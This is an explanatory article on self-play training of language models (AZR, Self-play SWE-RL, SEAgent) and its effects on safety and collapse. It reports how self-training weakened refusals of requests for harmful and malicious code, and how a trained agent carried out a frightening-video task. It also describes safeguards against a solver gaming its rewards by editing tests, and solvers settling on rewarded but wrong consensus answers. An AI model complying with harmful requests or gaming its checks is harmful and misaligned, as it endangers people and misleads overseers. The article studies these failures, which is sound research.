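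Before a bug enters training, the software runs the project to check that:

- the chosen tests pass on the original code;
- enough of them fail once the bug is in place;
- some of the failing tests pass again after the model weakens them;
- every file the model changed contributes to the bug.

For the last check, the software restores one changed file at a time and looks for at least one failing test that now passes. After the solver submits a repair, the software puts the original test files back before running them, so the solver can't succeed by editing the tests. It also deletes the project's version history, where the solver might otherwise find the original code. The solver earns 1 if every test passes and −1 if any fails. Failed repairs can become new bugs for the solver to fix.

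This is much stronger evidence than a majority vote. But it depends on tests already in the project, so the model is again only partly independent of human work. A repair could also pass every test and still be wrong in a situation they don't cover.

The method raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, the model scored higher than a version trained on human-written bug reports and tests.

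The researchers acknowledged that a model that can plant bugs and weaken tests could be misused to produce vulnerable or misleading code. This hazard is more concrete than the Llama model's output about outsmarting humans, because the training includes hiding bugs from tests. But their benchmarks measured how well the model repaired software, so they can't show whether it became more likely to plant bugs without being asked.

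### The objections on Slashdot

The two most prominent objections on Slashdot were a joke, "And the snake starts eating its tail", and a claim that the method was "overfitting" and would only amplify "GIGO" (garbage in, garbage out). Other readers rated both comments 5, the site's highest score, and labelled them "Insightful". The main replies defending AZR scored 3 or lower, so anyone who displayed only the top-rated comments would have seen the objections but not these replies.

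A model overfits when it learns its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. If AZR had only overfitted, its models would have improved at their own puzzles but not at other kinds of problem, so overfitting is a poor explanation for the 7B coder's large gain in mathematics.

"Garbage in, garbage out" is a more serious objection, and the replies refined it. One commenter pointed out that AZR has a clear reward to steer it towards working solutions, and compared it to AlphaGo, DeepMind's self-play program for Go. Another said that self-teaching should work well if the system has a valid test for its results, but that without one "you will probably amplify garbage." A third agreed and noted that AZR runs its programs.

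Among the later systems, Self-play SWE-RL checks answers by running code, as AZR does, while Agent0 relies on agreement among the solver's own answers. By the commenter's standard, the worry applies to Agent0 and to any future version of AZR in which a model judges office work.

But a valid test only catches wrong answers, and a problem with a correct answer can still be a waste of time. When the Self-play SWE-RL researchers simply asked the model to introduce bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. These bugs were real, but the model learned less from them than when the researchers told it to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes to the project. The commenters were right that running code provides a real test, but in this case the quality of the practice also depended on people noticing a problem and rewriting the prompt.

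### How "model collapse" and bias joined the list

The term "model collapse" came up on Slashdot in a discussion of a reader's question about whether AZR really learns, or whether it forgets everything when its context window (the text it can take into account at once) is cleared. AZR's training changes the model's parameters, so what it learns persists.

The conversation moved on to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. One commenter argued that teaching a model new facts this way takes a huge number of examples and causes "model collapse", in which the model forgets the rest of what it learned in pretraining. Researchers usually call this catastrophic forgetting, and use "model collapse" for the loss of accuracy and variety when successive generations of models train on model-generated text.

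Forgetting and model collapse call for different tests. Forgetting can happen even if people wrote all the new training examples, and a researcher would look for it by retesting old skills. To look for model collapse, the researcher would check what happens over repeated rounds of training on model-made data. Neither the snake joke nor the comment about fine-tuning included measurements of AZR, so they raise questions about it but provide no evidence.

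The technology site WebProNews published a longer list of warnings, covering bias, hallucination (when a model presents false information as fact) and model collapse. But it wrongly attributed AZR to the American company Anthropic, so the article can't serve as evidence about the system. It does illustrate how warnings spread, because all three are familiar criticisms of language models that a writer could attach to AZR without examining how it works.

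Few named researchers outside the project seem to have commented on AZR in January or February 2026, though the established press discussed self-improving AI more broadly. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026), published on 27 January, doesn't mention AZR but warns that the technology brings AI closer to real-world complexity, where errors, misuse and unintended consequences are harder to contain.

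The article covers several ideas under the name "recursive self-improvement". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, talked about models that continue to learn after their release. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that his company was working to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. AZR's learning stops when the training run ends, and people designed the algorithm that updates it, so it fits neither description.

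Hassabis's comparison with board games is more relevant. He told Axios that in chess it is relatively easy to check whether a planned move is legal, but the real world is "way messier, way more complicated than the game". AZR's Python puzzles are closer to chess in this respect, so good results on them are weak evidence that the same training would be safe or effective for office work.

Axios also reported on a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Its researchers warned that AI systems that help develop AI could make risks harder to detect and control. They said policymakers lack reliable information about how far companies have automated AI development and depend too much on what companies choose to disclose. They recommended better transparency and targeted reporting, but cautioned that badly designed rules could backfire. The concern about disclosure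 applies more to private company research than to an open-source project such as AZR.

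## Does self-teaching weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests?

Shao and colleagues measured a loss of safety in all four of their AZR models, which is much better evidence of a problem than the few passages behind the "uh-oh moment". But this doesn't show that self-set problems caused the loss, because other kinds of harmless training can weaken refusals too.

### Before and after AZR training

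Shao and colleagues tested the published 7B and 14B models, in both base and coder versions, with the same harmful requests before and after AZR training. They used three general benchmarks: HarmBench (400 requests), HEx-PHI (300) and SALAD-Bench (about 21,000). For the coder models they added RedCode-Gen, which contains 160 requests for malicious code such as viruses and ransomware. They made the requests directly, without tricks to get around refusals.

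A second language model judged the responses. The figures for the first three benchmarks are safe rates, the percentage of responses that the judge marked as safe. The RedCode-Gen figures are refusal rates, the percentage of requests that the tested model clearly declined.

| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
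| 14B base | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| 7B coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| 14B coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 figures fell. Some drops are too small to mean much alone, such as the 7B base model's drop on HEx-PHI, which comes from eight requests. But the same model's 6.2-point drop on SALAD-Bench amounts to about 1,300 more unsafe answers, far too many for an unlucky choice of questions to explain. The main remaining source of chance variation is the training, since each comparison involves a single run.

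The 7B coder refused 50 of the 160 requests for malicious code in RedCode-Gen before AZR training and only one afterwards. The 14B coder's refusals fell from 52 to eight.

To see when the loss happened, Shao and colleagues ran AZR themselves on the two 7B models for 200 steps and measured the HarmBench safe rate every ten steps. The smoothed curves trend clearly downward, and the researchers concluded that the damage builds up gradually. Each measurement could easily be off by a few points, so a change between two neighbouring checks means little, but a decline across about twenty checks is harder to dismiss. However, the run covered less than half of the original 500 steps, so it doesn't show whether the decline eventually levels off.

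### Less cautious, or just more capable?

A model's safe rate can fall without the model becoming less cautious. HarmBench's judge counts a response as unsafe only if it clearly carries out the harmful request, so a confused or irrelevant reply counts as safe. Training that makes a model better at answering questions can therefore lower its safe rate even if the model never refused anything. AZR improved all four models' average scores in coding and maths, so greater ability could account for part of the drop.

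This explanation fits the RedCode-Gen results poorly. The judge gave 0 to a clear refusal, 1 to irrelevant or completely wrong code, and higher scores to code that came closer to working malware. Only a 0 counted as a refusal. The coder models really had almost stopped refusing these requests. But Shao and colleagues didn't report the higher scores for these models, so we don't know how much of the code would have worked.

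Another objection is that base models have little safety to lose, and they do start from a low level. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, gave 1,000 harmful requests to the 7B Qwen2.5 base model and to the version with assistant training. The base model gave harmful replies to 26.1% of them and the assistant version to 14.3%. But base models evidently have some safety to lose, since the coder models refused nearly a third of the requests for malicious code, presumably because their pretraining text included conversations in which an assistant declined to help.

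This limits the practical importance of the result. A developer turning an AZR model into a chatbot would normally add assistant and safety training afterwards, which might affect refusals more than the few points lost beforehand. The loss is more worrying if developers apply AZR to a model that has already had safety training.

The judges can also be wrong. On HEx-PHI, the judge scored each response from 1 (safest) to 5 (most harmful), and Shao and colleagues counted everything except a 5 as safe, even though the judge was instructed to give a 4 to responses with explicitly prohibited content. This makes the models look safer on HEx-PHI than they are, both before and after training. In other experiments, the researchers found good agreement between their language-model judges and human judges, but they reported no such check for the AZR results. Judging errors could explain the whole drop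 only if the judges erred differently on the trained models, for instance by treating more fluent answers as more harmful.

The tests covered only the Qwen models. We therefore don't know whether the Llama model behind the "uh-oh moment" also became less safe.

### Are the self-made problems to blame?

To find the cause in the 7B coder model, Shao and colleagues first examined the problems and solutions it had produced during self-play. They found ordinary coding tasks with nothing explicitly harmful in them. This is evidence against the LessWrong participant's idea that the proposer would seek out problems the solver was reluctant to answer.

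The researchers then took the original coder model and fine-tuned it on the solutions to every problem that the self-play model had solved correctly. In this method, called supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers, so this version learned from the same kind of material without proposing problems or receiving rewards. Its HarmBench safe rate was 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after self-play and 70.5% for the original model.

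So AZR's self-play weakened refusal less than simple imitation of its results did. Shao and colleagues took this as a sign that optimisation pressure, the push to get better at the task, may be a main cause. A more cautious conclusion is that refusal can weaken without either the proposer's reward or the contest between proposer and solver. Many kinds of further training might have the same effect.

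The experiment doesn't rule out the self-made problems as a cause, because both versions learned from them. To test this, the researchers would have needed a third version trained on problems written by people.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) made a related comparison using ordinary questions instead of code. They fine-tuned models either on harmless answers written by people or on the models' own answers. Training on the models' own answers damaged safety much less. For one set of questions, it improved safety after the first pass through the data, but safety later fell slightly below its starting level. The researchers concluded that the damage depends more on how new the material is to the model than on fine-tuning itself.

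If so, self-made data should do less damage than human data, which fits poorly with the 18-point loss after supervised fine-tuning on the AZR solutions. One possible reason is that the model writing the solutions changed throughout training, so later solutions may have been quite unlike anything the original coder model would have written.

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, provide more evidence that a model's refusal can weaken without self-set problems. After harmless training in maths, code or science, models from several families, including some trained only with reinforcement learning, complied with harmful requests far more often than before. They could still recognise harmful requests when asked to classify them, so they had become more willing to comply rather than simply losing the relevant knowledge.

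*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises research on why harmless training can weaken refusal. Safety training seems to act mainly on the first few words of a response and on a small share of the parameters, so later training can easily disturb its effects. AZR's training could do this because, over hundreds of steps, its solver is never given a problem it should refuse.

### The evidence from ordinary reinforcement learning

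Cho and colleagues came to a more reassuring conclusion about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on existing maths and coding problems. Averaged over their comparisons, the rate of harmful replies fell by 3.2 percentage points after this training, whereas it rose by almost 25 points after supervised fine-tuning.

The average hides a lot of variation. These are the results for their largest set of requests, the same 1,000 as above, according to HarmBench's judge:

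| Starting model | Training | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | reinforcement learning, maths | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| 7B assistant | reinforcement learning, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| 7B assistant | reinforcement learning, maths | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| 32B assistant | reinforcement learning, maths | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| 7B maths model | reinforcement learning, maths (GRPO algorithm) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
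| 7B maths model | reinforcement learning, maths (REINFORCE++ algorithm) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| 32B assistant | supervised fine-tuning, OpenThinker | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| 32B assistant | supervised fine-tuning, s1.1 | 9.9% | 50.3% |

Both large improvements came from a specialised maths model that started out very unsafe. In the other four reinforcement learning runs, harmful replies became slightly more common. Most of these increases could be due to chance, but the 32B model's rise of 5.8 points probably isn't. That rise is about as large as the drops Shao and colleagues found on HarmBench. The same model showed little consistent change on the four smaller sets of requests.

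The first row is the most useful comparison for AZR because it uses the same starting model as AZR's 7B base version. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the model's rate of harmful replies by 2.1 points on this set, while AZR training lowered its HarmBench safe rate by 4.5 points. The two studies used different questions and prompts, so the gap between those numbers is weak evidence about the effect of self-play. A second judge, which rated harmfulness from 0 to 4, found a slight improvement after the ordinary training, from 1.70 to 1.69. When effects are this small, whether a model appears to have become safer or less safe can depend on the judge.

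Cho and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why this kind of training should preserve safety. Suppose a model can follow several lines of reasoning in response to a prompt. Each has a chance g of earning the reward and a chance s of being safe. With a KL penalty of strength β, ideal training multiplies the probability of each line by a weight w = exp(g/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The change in average safety is then at most:

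|Cov(s, w)| / E[w]

Here E[w] is the average weight under the starting model, and Cov(s, w) measures how much safety and weight rise and fall together. If rewarded lines of reasoning are no more or less safe than the others, the covariance is zero and average safety stays the same.

The argument gives little reassurance about AZR, which trains without the penalty, so β is zero and the formula no longer applies. The argument also treats each prompt separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt. Training on Python puzzles can therefore change how the network responds to a request for ransomware, even if no puzzle mentions malware.

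How much training changes the model may matter more than who wrote the problems. The safety losses seem to follow roughly the same order as the parameter changes Chae and colleagues measured, with AZR between ordinary reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from separate experiments with different models.

### What happens to models with safety training?

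Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, tested models that were safer to begin with. They used three small models that had already been trained as assistants: Qwen3-4B, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. They trained each one for 500 steps with AZR and, in separate runs, with EVOL-RL, another self-training method. They then measured how many of the 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark each model refused.

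The models refused 96% to 99% of the requests at first, but only about 70% to 75% after training with either method. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps, and the rates had roughly levelled off by the end. The researchers also continued one Gemma-2-2B run for 5,000 steps, after which the model refused 61%. They didn't say which method they used for this run.

A drop of about 25 points is several times larger than the 4 to 8 points that Shao and colleagues measured on HarmBench. This is what one would expect if the base models had less safety to lose, and it means the base models' smaller drops shouldn't reassure anyone who plans to use AZR on a finished assistant. The result also extends the finding beyond Qwen to a Llama model, although not the one from the "uh-oh moment".

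Two details of the study are reasons for caution. The same final refusal rate, 69.85%, appears for Qwen3-4B in one experiment and for the larger Gemma-2-9B in another. A single test on 520 requests also couldn't produce that rate, since 363 refusals would give 69.81% and 364 would give 70%. The figure may be an average over several tests, and the repetition may be a coincidence, but an independent replication would help.

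Liu and colleagues didn't train the same models on human-written problems, so their study can't show whether the self-made curriculum made the loss worse. The closest comparison is the 7B assistant trained on existing coding problems in Cho and colleagues' study. That assistant's rate of harmful replies hardly changed. Self-set problems may weaken refusal more, but the difference could also come from the smaller models, the different test questions or AZR's lack of a KL penalty.

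To separate these explanations, researchers could train one assistant model with AZR and an identical copy on human-written coding problems, for the same number of steps and without a KL penalty in either run. If only the AZR copy stopped refusing harmful requests, the self-made curriculum would be the likely cause. Repeating both runs with the penalty would show how much the penalty helps preserve refusals.

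### An agent that learned to use a computer

Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, a 7B model that operates a computer by clicking and typing. This makes it closer than AZR to the office and web tasks that WIRED suggested as a future use of self-play. During training, a curriculum generator gives SEAgent increasingly difficult tasks based on what it can already do.

The researchers gave SEAgent 140 risky tasks before and after this training. The share it completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The largest increase was on phishing website tasks, from 18.2% to 71.4%, while the share fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving CAPTCHAs (tests meant to block automated programs). Categories averaged only about 14 tasks each, so the results for individual categories are very uncertain.

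In one example, a user asked the agent to insert a horrific picture into a normal video, with a caption meant to frighten people on social media. The agent refused before training, but afterwards it opened an image editor, typed the caption and saved the file. Shao and colleagues described the change as "catastrophic forgetting" of risk awareness, and reported that the agent had also lost its ability to refuse other harmful or biased instructions.

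As with the AZR models, greater ability explains part of the change. SEAgent's success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 4.4% to 31.8% in a word processor and from 11.8% to 35.3% in a video player. An agent that finishes more tasks of every kind will also finish more unsafe ones. The researchers tried to account for this by having GPT-4o judge how often the agent intended to do the unsafe task, whether or not it succeeded. That rate also rose in most categories.

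The examples aren't equally convincing. In one task, the user asked the agent to put a question to a chatbot on a website that the browser marked as not secure. In the printed record, the original agent clicks on the text box, waits and then reports failure. It might have been cautious, or it might have given up. Its refusal to make the frightening video is a much clearer example of refusal.

An agent can become less safe even if its parameters don't change. Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent built on a much larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through real software problems and saved the strategies it learned. The model refused 99.4% of the malicious requests in RedCode-Gen without these strategies in its prompt, and 54.4% with them.

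*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem with saved experience. Its researchers read through cases in which an agent's response changed from safe to unsafe, and found that records of harmless tasks could make an agent more likely to act when it should have held back. A similar cause may explain the other results in this section, since AZR, SEAgent and the coding agent all learn by practising completing tasks, with few or no examples of when to decline one.

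### Attempts to restore or protect refusals

Shao and colleagues tried to restore the 7B base model's safety after AZR training. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one response over another, with 1,000 response pairs from an existing safety dataset. The model's HarmBench safe rate rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the 64.0% measured before AZR training.

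The researchers judged the repair insufficient, but the gap that remained was only five requests out of 400, which could easily be chance. The coder models, which had almost stopped refusing requests for malicious code, would have been a tougher test of the repair, but the researchers reported results only for the 7B base model.

Adding safety examples during training may work better. Yong and Bach mixed just 50 into a set of 1,000 reasoning examples, and the resulting model refused more than 95% of harmful requests without losing reasoning ability. They used supervised fine-tuning, so AZR might respond differently. Shao and colleagues argue that such fixes are harder in self-training because nobody curates the data. But a developer could still alternate AZR's own problems with a few human-written safety examples, though they would have to give up the claim that AZR uses no human data.

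Liu and colleagues tried two ways to protect refusals during self-training. The simpler one penalized unsafe outputs, as scored by a separate model. This slowed the loss of safety but also reduced the gains in ability.

Their other method, circuit anchoring, works on the model's internal activity. It has three stages:

1. A tool called a transcoder breaks the model's activity down into many simple components, called features. The researchers estimate how strongly each feature pushes the model towards refusing a set of 1,429 harmful prompts, and keep the strongest 1.2% to 1.8% as the "safety circuit".
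2. They check that the circuit really affects refusals. Switching it off in the Llama model cut refusals on AdvBench from 96.2% to 48.7%, while scaling the same number of random features had no consistent effect.
3. During self-training, they add a penalty that grows as the circuit's activity moves away from its original pattern. The rest of the model can change freely.

With the circuit anchored, all three models kept refusing more than 95% of harmful requests, and their abilities improved about as much as they did without anchoring. In the 5,000-step run, the anchored Gemma-2-2B model refused 95.8% of harmful requests and had an ability score of 45.4, compared with 45.8 for the unanchored version.

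The method can also make a model refuse harmless requests. When the researchers varied the penalty's strength in the Llama model, they chose a setting that kept these refusals "below 18%". A chatbot that refused one in six ordinary requests would frustrate its users. The researchers also report the chosen strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. The difference matters because their tests found that weak penalties gave too little protection.

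Self-play can also train refusals directly. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), the same model writes attacks and learns to resist them, so its training explicitly rewards safe responses.

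## Can a model trained on its own problems collapse?

A model can lose its refusals and still be good at maths. The Slashdot joke about a snake eating its tail was about a different failure, in which training on self-made material ruins the model's abilities. One version is model collapse, the loss of accuracy and variety mentioned earlier. Another is self-play collapse, in which rewards stop tracking correct answers or the self-made tasks become degenerate. Model collapse is better known, but self-play collapse is closer to what could go wrong in AZR.

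### How copying a copy loses information

The warning about model collapse comes mainly from a paper in *Nature*, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues asked what would happen to language models as AI-written text filled the web and became training data. They distinguished an early stage, in which a model loses information about rare cases, from a late stage, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and has far less variety.

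Repeatedly fitting a bell curve to its own samples is a simple example of the process. Suppose the first curve has a variance, a measure of its width, of 1. If we draw 100 random numbers from it and fit a new curve to them, the new variance is their average squared distance from their own mean. These distances are slightly too small on average because the mean is calculated from the same numbers, so the expected variance is 99/100 of the old one. If we then discard the old numbers, draw 100 from the new curve and repeat, the expected variance falls by another 1% each round. After 100 rounds, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original. With 10,000 numbers a round, it would fall by only 0.01% each round.

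Statisticians can correct this bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100, which keeps the expected variance at 1. But Shumailov and colleagues proved that with a fixed sample size, the curve's variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1, while its expected distance from the original data grows without limit. The variance shrinks because random errors multiply from round to round. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall, for example, leaves 99% of the starting value. In a few runs the curve grows very wide, which keeps the average variance at 1, but in a typical run the variance shrinks by about 1% a round.

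Rare events disappear even faster. An event with a probability of 1 in 200 is missing from about 61% of samples of 100. If the next model learns only from such a sample, it gives the event a probability of zero, and no later generation can bring it back.

Shumailov and colleagues then tested a small language model from Meta, with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a replacement dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later models predicted real text less well. They produced more of the sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly. These runs also used ten passes through the data instead of five, so the real data may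 not be the only reason for the smaller drop.

### Real data and checked answers

The abstract of the *Nature* paper attributes collapse to "indiscriminate use" of model-made content, and later work has focused on how that content is used. According to *Technohybridism* (2026), which summarises this research, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse can be avoided if synthetic data are added to the real data instead of replacing them. In the bell-curve example, this would mean keeping the first 100 numbers and fitting each new curve to all the numbers drawn so far.

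*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (November 2026) gives a sharper result for bell curves in several dimensions. Any fixed share of real data above zero prevents collapse in the long run, and so does a shrinking share if it doesn't shrink too quickly. But the estimate of the mean approaches the truth more slowly as the share of real data gets close to zero, so a tiny amount may be little help over any practical number of rounds. The long-run guarantee also doesn't rule out a lot of damage in the first few rounds. This may be why other researchers sound much more pessimistic. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, for example, describes collapse as highly sensitive to even minimal amounts of synthetic data.

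Checking the synthetic data is another way to avoid indiscriminate use. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and concluded that self-training works where answers can be checked, as in code and maths, and degrades where they can't. They ranked checks from the strongest, formal verifiers, down to a model's assessment of its own work, and found that stronger checks went with stronger demonstrated improvement. Most of the papers were only months old, and a survey can't separate the effect of checking from other differences between tasks such as coding and essay writing.

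### Correct answers, but about what?

AZR trains on no human-written problems, so it can't rely on a share of real data, but running the code gives it a strong check on answers. Suppose the proposer writes a function and comments that it returns the largest number in a list, but a bug makes it return the smallest. The executor runs the code and records the smallest number. A solver that relies on the comment gets no reward, so the proposer's mistake doesn't become the correct answer for the next round. In the *Nature* experiment, by contrast, each model learned to reproduce the previous model's text, errors included.

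The executor's checks don't screen out repetition, so a function that adds up the odd numbers in a list passes even if the model has already written thousands like it. Variety could also shrink because the proposer's prompt includes six old programs as examples, and the new programs the model writes then become examples too.

Zhao and colleagues usually picked the examples uniformly from the whole buffer, so an old program was as likely to appear as a new one. When they tried favouring recent programs, they "observed potential collapse". They gave no measurements and didn't say whether the programs, the rewards or the test scores had collapsed. They said that they chose uniform sampling "for its simplicity", not as a safeguard.

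Still, the result is what one would expect from research on model collapse. The deduction buffer starts with 256 triplets and gains up to 64 per step, so by step 100 it could hold 6,656. Under uniform sampling, about half of the sampled examples would then date from before step 48. Favouring recent programs is more like replacing the data every round. The analogy is imperfect because the model wrote even the oldest triplets itself, but it had barely begun this training when it wrote them, so its output was still close in variety to its human-written pretraining text.

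In the main runs, as described earlier, the programs became more complex and varied. The researchers tracked two measures of variety for the 7B base model:

- the edit distance between a new program and the examples in its prompt, meaning how many changes to the code's structure would turn one into the other;
- the rarity of each answer, calculated as 1 minus the share of all past answers that were the same.

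Both measures rose during training, which is evidence against a collapse in which the proposer keeps writing the same program. It is weaker evidence that the model practised a wider range of skills. Longer programs contain more code to edit and tend to return more unusual answers, so both measures could have risen just because the programs got longer.

*R-Diverse* (2026) calls this problem the "diversity illusion". Problems can look different but require the same reasoning, and a proposer can cycle through old themes if the system compares new problems only with others in the current batch. AZR's uniform sampling gives some protection against cycling because it draws examples from the whole history of problems. But edit distance can't detect when two different-looking programs require the same reasoning.

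A task can easily become degenerate while remaining valid, as happened in one of the AZR team's experiments. The researchers asked the proposer to build new programs out of old ones, hoping the problems would get progressively harder. The model often wrote a new function that just returned the old function's result. The code ran and the answer was correct, but the problem was no harder than before. The team dropped the idea because it brought no significant improvement.

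### A narrower range of answers

When Chae and colleagues ran AZR on the 3B and 7B coder models, they looked for narrowing inside the models by measuring entropy. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next fragments of text and low when it nearly always picks the same one. A 50–50 choice between two fragments has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99–1 choice has an entropy of 0.06.

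Entropy fell in both models, at different rates, and the researchers called this "entropy collapse". The finding is less alarming than the name suggests, because ordinary reinforcement learning also lowers entropy, and a model that has learned the right answer should be less uncertain. However, a model with few alternatives left has little chance of finding a better approach.

The proposer's entropy stayed higher than the solver's. When the researchers stopped training the proposer in a 3B run, overall entropy stayed higher than when they trained both roles. They suggested that training both doubles the pressure on the shared parameters. Developers therefore face a tradeoff, since training the proposer improves scores a little but may make the model lose variety sooner.

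The problems still became harder as entropy fell, and the trained 7B model adjusted the length of its answers to the difficulty of the problems more than its base model did. So the curriculum can keep advancing while entropy falls, at least for a few hundred steps.

The pass@k results described earlier gave no sign that AZR had widened the range of problems the models could solve, but they showed no significant loss of range either. Chae and colleagues thought AZR might preserve that range better than ordinary reinforcement learning, perhaps because the problems keep changing.

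### Which part of the system prevents collapse?

The most direct test of self-play collapse is *Survive or Collapse*, published in May 2026. Pu, Weng and colleagues trained the four-billion-parameter base model Qwen3-4B for up to 700 steps in a loop modelled on AZR. As in AZR, one model was both the proposer and the solver. The main task was AZR's deduction task, in which the model predicts the output of a Python program.

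The researchers also built an artificial version of this task, using a small language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, when x = 3 and y = 4, MAX(ADD(x, y), MUL(x, y)) equals 12. The model hadn't seen this language in pretraining, and every valid expression has exactly one whole-number answer. If training collapsed on both tasks, Python's quirks couldn't be the only cause.

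They varied two parts of the system separately. One was the data gate, the rule for which self-made tasks may enter training. With the gate on, a Python program had to run successfully and give the same output twice, much as in AZR. With the gate off, any response the software could parse entered training.

The other part was the reward, which some solvers earned for matching the executor's answer and others for matching their own other answers. In the second version, the solver answered each problem 16 times, and each answer's reward was the share of the 16 that matched it. If 12 answers were "7", each of them earned 0.75, whether or not 7 was correct.

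The proposer's reward was one minus the solver's success rate. In some runs, the solver succeeded by matching the executor's output, and in others by matching the output the proposer had claimed for its own program. The printed formula omits AZR's rule that the proposer gets no reward for a problem the solver never solves.

The table shows the accuracy of each version on test problems. The untrained model scored about 14% on the Python task and 53% on the artificial one.

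| Data gate | Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | true answers | true answers | 71% | 61% |
| On | true answers | agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | its own claimed answers | agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | true answers | true answers | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | its own claimed answers | true answers | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | true answers | agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
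| Off | its own claimed answers | agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

On the Python task, every version with the gate learned, while every version without it ended up far worse than the untrained model. The versions without the gate also got worse at predicting inputs and writing code, two skills they hadn't been training on. Pu and colleagues concluded that a strict gate was enough to keep training stable under every reward they tested, and that no reward was enough without the gate.

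The second half of that conclusion needs a qualification. On the artificial task, solvers rewarded for true answers stayed close to the untrained score even with the gate off, so they neither collapsed nor learned much. Pu and colleagues explain that the artificial language itself acts as a gate, because it can't produce an ambiguous answer. Training problems therefore need one definite answer, which either a filter or the language can guarantee.

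The solver climbed from 14% to 67% in Python without any reward for correct answers. Agreement can only reinforce answers that the model already gives fairly often, so much of the gain must have come from abilities that the base model had but used unreliably. This fits what Chae and colleagues found in AZR.

### Two ways to fail, and a paradox

Without the gate, the Python runs failed for different reasons depending on the solver's reward.

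When the reward depended on agreement, the easiest way to earn it was to give the same answer every time. Once all 16 answers matched, each earned the maximum reward of 1, and the algorithm had no differences in reward left to learn from. Within about 200 steps, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy had reached nearly 1.0, the largest possible value, which means its answers almost always matched and were almost always wrong.

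The researchers found that once the solver had settled on a false consensus, ambiguous problems earned higher rewards than clean ones. The reward might be expected to protect the model from bad problems, because confusing problems should produce disagreement and so earn little.

When the reward depended on true answers, the problems themselves deteriorated. The proposer wrote programs whose output depended on incidental details, such as how Python displays decimals or orders the contents of a set. A solver can't learn to predict an output that changes for no visible reason, so it learns little from being rewarded for matching it.

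Without the gate, and with a solver rewarded for agreement, giving the proposer access to true answers made the Python run collapse faster. This is surprising because one would expect such a proposer to be safer than one relying on its own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox".

They attribute this to the kind of problem such a proposer writes. Access to true answers steers the proposer towards clean, well-structured programs. A solver can easily give one consistent answer to a clean program, and its reward does not require that answer to be correct. The solver therefore reaches a false consensus sooner than it would on messy problems, where its answers vary more.

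The reward formula suggests another reason. The proposer's reward rises as the solver's true accuracy falls, so it is highest for problems the solver consistently gets wrong. This gives the proposer an incentive to supply more of them. The proposer has access to the correct answers, but the solver never receives them as corrections.

The paradox concerns the speed of collapse, but the researchers gave no exact step counts for the two runs. Both runs ended below 1% in Python. On the artificial task, the version with the better-informed proposer finished higher, at 38% against 18%. AZR avoids the paradox because its solver earns rewards only for answers that the executor confirms. A future system that kept AZR's proposer but rewarded the solver for majority agreement instead would be more exposed to it.

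### How much leakage is too much?

Filters make mistakes in practice, so Pu and colleagues also tested one that let through a fixed share of the programs it should have rejected. They used the most vulnerable pair of rewards, in which the proposer's reward relied on its own claimed answers and the solver's on agreement.

At 5% leakage, the gap between reward and accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy on the Python task fell only slightly, from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% at 20% leakage but fell to 0.4% at 40%.

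The collapse barely showed on a broader test that mixed in other kinds of problem. At 40% leakage, the model could no longer do the task it was practising, but it scored 32.9% on the mixed test, slightly above its starting score of 31.3%. A developer watching only an average of several benchmarks could easily have missed the collapse.

These thresholds aren't precise. In another experiment, the researchers kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then allowed 5% leakage. At step 500, the model scored 48.1%, compared with 68.6% for a run that stayed strict. But 5% leakage from the beginning had done almost no harm. Large variation between runs is a more likely explanation than a clean start making the model more fragile, but this is hard to check because the researchers reported only one result for each setting.

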